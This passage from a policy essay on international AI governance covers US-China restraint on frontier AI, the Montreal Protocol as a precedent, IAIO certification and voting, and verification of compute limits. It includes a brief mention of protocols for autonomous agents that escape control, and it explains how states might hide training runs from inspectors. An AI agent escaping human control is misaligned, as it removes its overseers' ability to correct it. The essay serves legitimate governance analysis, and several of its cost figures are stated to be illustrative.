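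Timing is the plan's biggest weakness, as its supporters partly concede. If a government believed that superintelligence was close and would give it permanent dominance, it might accept several years of isolation to build it first. The coalition would therefore have to act early, when the danger is least obvious and its members are least willing to make sacrifices.

Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the American government did not seriously consider the effect on its allies when it shut off Fable 5. He concludes that economic ties do not truly bind such an administration. If he is right, threatening a larger loss would not help much. But the same administration agreed to a truce with China over rare earths, giving ground when the loss was large and immediate, which suggests that his conclusion is too strong.

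Other proposals aim at independence rather than restraint. ECFR wants the EU and its partners to pool the cost of developing frontier AI, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can preserve a real choice of technology. If they succeeded, they could enforce a ban on American models much more easily. But they would also have leading developers of their own, who would lobby against strict limits as Mistral already has, and the race would have another competitor.

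*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with the United States and China instead of a coalition of other states. The two would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development would join them. Dutch or Taiwanese hardware would then help sustain an agreement that the two leading powers had already chosen to make.

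## Restraint by the leading powers' own consent

The United States and China might accept limits on AI that nobody could force on them. Each might do so to get the other to hold back too, to reduce shared dangers, or to stop its firms losing business to less regulated rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such an agreement. A coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research, and verification would make up for their lack of trust.

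In the leverage test, consent lowers K, the compliance cost, while trade pressure raises the loss from refusing. Suppose that of the $200 billion a year a demanding standard costs a leading power, $50 billion is administration and lost business and $150 billion is lost advantage over its rival. If the rival keeps to the same limit, the leading power loses no advantage and is also safer, which it values at, say, $80 billion a year. It then gains a net $30 billion a year by complying, even if nobody threatens its trade.

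If the rival cheats, the leading power pays the full $200 billion and gets no extra safety. If it puts the chance that the rival will comply at p, its expected cost in billions of dollars is 200 − 230p. The table uses the two expected trade losses from the earlier example to show how confident the leading power must be in the rival's compliance before it accepts. Like the earlier figures, these are invented.

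| Trade threat | Expected loss from refusing ($ billion a year) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87% |
| Enforcement unlikely | 12 | 82% |
| Enforcement likely | 54 | 63% |

Even a trade threat too weak by itself to make a leading power comply can help that power reach a bargain with its rival. But the threat helps very little if it is unlikely to be enforced, and the leading power still has to be fairly confident that its rival will comply.

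### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. It combined cuts by the main producers with trade limits on countries that stayed out.

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978 and pushed for deep international cuts in the 1980s. The cuts were in its own interest. According to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion, and expected benefits of more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone, mostly from preventing skin cancer. K was therefore negative, whatever other countries did.

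American CFC manufacturers had resisted further cuts, partly because national rules would bind them and not their European competitors. In 1986 their trade association and DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits. DuPont was working on substitutes and earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs. A company like Anthropic or OpenAI earns nearly all its revenue from AI and has no harmless substitute to sell in place of a more capable model.

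The trade limits were similar to the import and export conditions. From 1990 members had to refuse CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them and restricted products that contained the gases. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it followed the rules. Members also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the gases, but in 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. An import condition that covered every product designed with uncertified AI would face much the same difficulty.

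Consent explains most of what the United States did under the Montreal Protocol. The treaty could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it, so the trade ban could not start until the treaty covered most of the market. Europe's case is less clear because the European Community, a large CFC exporter, resisted deep cuts, and some members of the US Congress proposed restricting imports from countries that did not limit the gases. That threat may have had some influence, but European governments also faced growing scientific evidence and pressure from their own voters.

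Trade pressure probably mattered more for countries that joined later. South Korea, which exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, but only after richer members had agreed to pay poorer ones for the extra costs of switching. The economist Scott Barrett considers the trade limits more important, arguing in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that they kept production from moving to non-members and made staying outside unattractive once most countries had joined. He may well be right about how the treaty became nearly universal. But the threat worked because it came from the largest economies, which faced no such threat from a comparable group.

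The comparison therefore weakens the case that certification could bring in the leading powers, but gives more support to the idea that it could extend an agreement they have already made. It offers little guidance on how to reach such an agreement in AI, because no country gained a military advantage by making more CFCs than its rival.

### The great powers' doubts about a shared regulator

Trager and colleagues recognised in 2023 that the great powers would be harder to unite on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. The nuclear powers all want to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, which makes the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, easier to run. In AI, powerful states disagree about regulation itself, and some might use the IAIO's monitoring to learn what the best firms in rival countries can do. States are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets.

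The main remedy in the 2023 proposal is to leave inspection to national regulators. This protects secrets but weakens the assurance that each leading power would want from the other. To explain why smaller states might welcome IAIO monitoring, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that a notice that a building's owner had checked the lift himself would be less credible than one from an outside inspector. His point applies even more to the United States and China, since neither would have much faith in the other's regulator.

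The IAIO would audit the regulators, but it might not learn enough about a laboratory to notice a regulator ignoring a secret project. Trager and colleagues mention that some states might run their own checks on foreign firms and regulators, as the FAA does in aviation. They warn that such checks would be controversial and might make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

Their other remedy is to give advanced AI states a larger say in the organisation. They suggest reserving board seats for them, as the IAEA does for the ten countries its previous board considered most advanced in nuclear technology. The seats would change hands as other countries caught up. Other options are to weight votes by economic output or to decide by consensus, which in practice tends to favour powerful states. Without some such privilege, the leading states might not join.

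If each state voted in proportion to its share of world output, the United States would have 26 per cent of the vote and China 17 per cent. Together they could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. Without China, the United States would need allies with a little over 7 per cent of the vote to do the same. Under simple majority rule, the other states could outvote both, but only if nearly nine-tenths of their votes went the same way.

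A larger say in the standards would let the leading powers write ones they already meet. Suppose American and Chinese developers all test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A standard requiring such tests would place almost no burden on the two countries, which would get their certificates without changing what they build. A smaller state, however, would have to set up a regulator, pass an audit and join the trade ban.

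Such a standard could still make it harder for either country to abandon the tests later. But the United States dropped its register of company owners despite the poor rating that followed, so this protection might not survive a change of government. Giving other states more votes would not solve the problem either, because a leading power that lost a vote on a burdensome standard could leave.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

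The United States and China set up formal talks on AI in 2026, but by late November they had not announced any limit on what their developers may train. China presented the talks as an outcome of the presidents' May summit in Beijing, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent wanted an incident line and then shared protocols for dealing with autonomous agents that escape control and non-state actors with cyber and biological weapons. These dangers threaten both countries, and guarding against most of them would not require either to give up its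 place in the AI race.

The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel a few days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. VOA reported that in mid-November the emergency mechanism was still not operating and officials relied mainly on direct contact with each other.

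A channel like this could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that the two sides did not need to trust each other first, only to recognise that both were vulnerable. But earlier channels have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The plan also leaves out private companies, which would probably be the first to notice many AI incidents.

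Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, they did not put this in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

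The understanding goes further than one from late 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. It is also the most specific limit on using AI the two countries have agreed to, and it concerns military systems, which certification would not cover.

On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", which might come closer to restraining frontier AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Yet that same week he had rejected "globalist regulation" of AI.

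Those two statements are compatible if he wants a private bargain with China and no international body. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China would involve other states more. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). An IAIO would suit China's position much better than America's.

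### What each side says about slowing down

Neither government has said it wants to slow its own developers. In Shenzhen, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching, but that he would not permit rules that destroyed its potential. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China says AI must stay under human control but objects to measures that could prevent the country from catching up.

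These positions make an equal limit hard to design. Capping both countries at the level of today's most capable American model would let China catch up, while an immediate halt to training larger models would keep China behind. A limit on particular dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, avoids much of this dispute because neither country needs them in its commercial products.

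Even where the United States and China share an interest in restraint, their armed forces may want exceptions. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, considers the safety of the most advanced AI systems a shared interest, much as avoiding accidental nuclear war was for the United States and the Soviet Union. But he doubts that either country will give up using AI for cyberattacks or for disrupting an enemy's AI.

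American companies have been more willing than their government to talk about slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in September, though he wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

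The accord may reassure the signatories that their American competitors will bear similar costs. It does not bind Chinese developers, and it has no legal force in the United States. It could still be a useful first draft of a law, particularly if the outside auditors find real faults.

### What each side would need to check

The Montreal Protocol's members had an advantage over AI regulators because CFCs escape into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. An illegal training run would leave no such trace for scientists in other countries to measure.

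In November 2026, twelve researchers from the United States, China and Europe took up this problem in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that governments first have to turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. They distinguish three complementary ways to check those claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Two of the researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, had also worked on the 2023 certification proposal.

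A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to verify, but a promise that no company will train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence is much easier to check. Inspectors could examine a data centre's records. A mathematical proof could show, without revealing the model, that the machines did the declared work. Devices in the data centre could also record how its chips are being used.

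A higher limit is easier to check because exceeding it takes more chips. At the speed assumed earlier, about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete 10^26 operations in three months. If China has about 11 per cent of the world's computing power, it has the equivalent of roughly 1.9 million H100s and could hide a run of that size by concealing less than 2 per cent of them. The United States has far more chips, so it would need to conceal an even smaller share. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would need about 320,000 chips, or 17 per cent of the Chinese total, which would be much harder to hide.

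A high limit is therefore easier to verify than a low one, though better algorithms would gradually let a developer do more without exceeding it. A developer could also cheat by spreading the work over a longer period or across several sites. To catch this, inspectors would need a good count of chips as well as access to the large data centres that both sides already know about. American export controls make chips harder to count because they give Chinese buyers a reason to hide where theirs came from.

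Shih and colleagues caution that the methods differ in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Developing the methods together also carries risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technical cooperation could help Chinese developers, and that even a few months' lead might matter if progress speeds up. Discussing risk-management frameworks would be less risky, according to the report, but it would not show either government whether the other was training a forbidden model.

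The Carnegie Endowment recommends a modest start called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would share some information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities, so that both could improve their own safety work. This requires hardly any trust, since a country that receives a good test can use it even if the other side never does. It could also give technical experts on both sides practice before they attempt anything as intrusive as inspecting data centres.

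### What certification would add to a bargain

If the United States and China agreed on limits, certification could turn those limits into a common standard. The two countries have separate frameworks for managing AI risks, and "joint guardrails" could mean different things in each. An IAIO standard would have to define the models it covered, the tests they had to pass and the regulator's powers. Once these were written down, the two presidents might find that they had agreed on less than they thought.

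Regular audits would create a public record. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is known mainly from what Bessent said on television, so either side could later dispute what it had promised. Published audits would give legislators and critics in the United States specific evidence to cite, as FATF's findings on company ownership did. They would probably have less effect in China, where the government can more easily suppress criticism.

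The greatest benefit would come from extending the bargain to other states. If the United States and China both made the certificate a condition of supply, importers could no longer avoid it by switching between them, and most dependent states would find even a fairly expensive standard worth meeting.

Certification would do much less to keep the United States and China in the agreement. If China broke a joint limit, the United States could resume training larger models, and it would probably do so long before the IAIO had finished an audit and withdrawn China's certificate. China could respond in the same way to an American breach. Each would worry more about the other's response than about losing sales in Brazil or Canada.

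In the strong form of the regime, withdrawing a leading power's certificate could even set off the cascade of exits that Trager and colleagues fear. Negotiators might avoid this by giving the United States and China a separate penalty. If either broke the limit, the other could suspend its own compliance for a fixed period. Both would keep their certificates while inspectors tried to establish what had happened.
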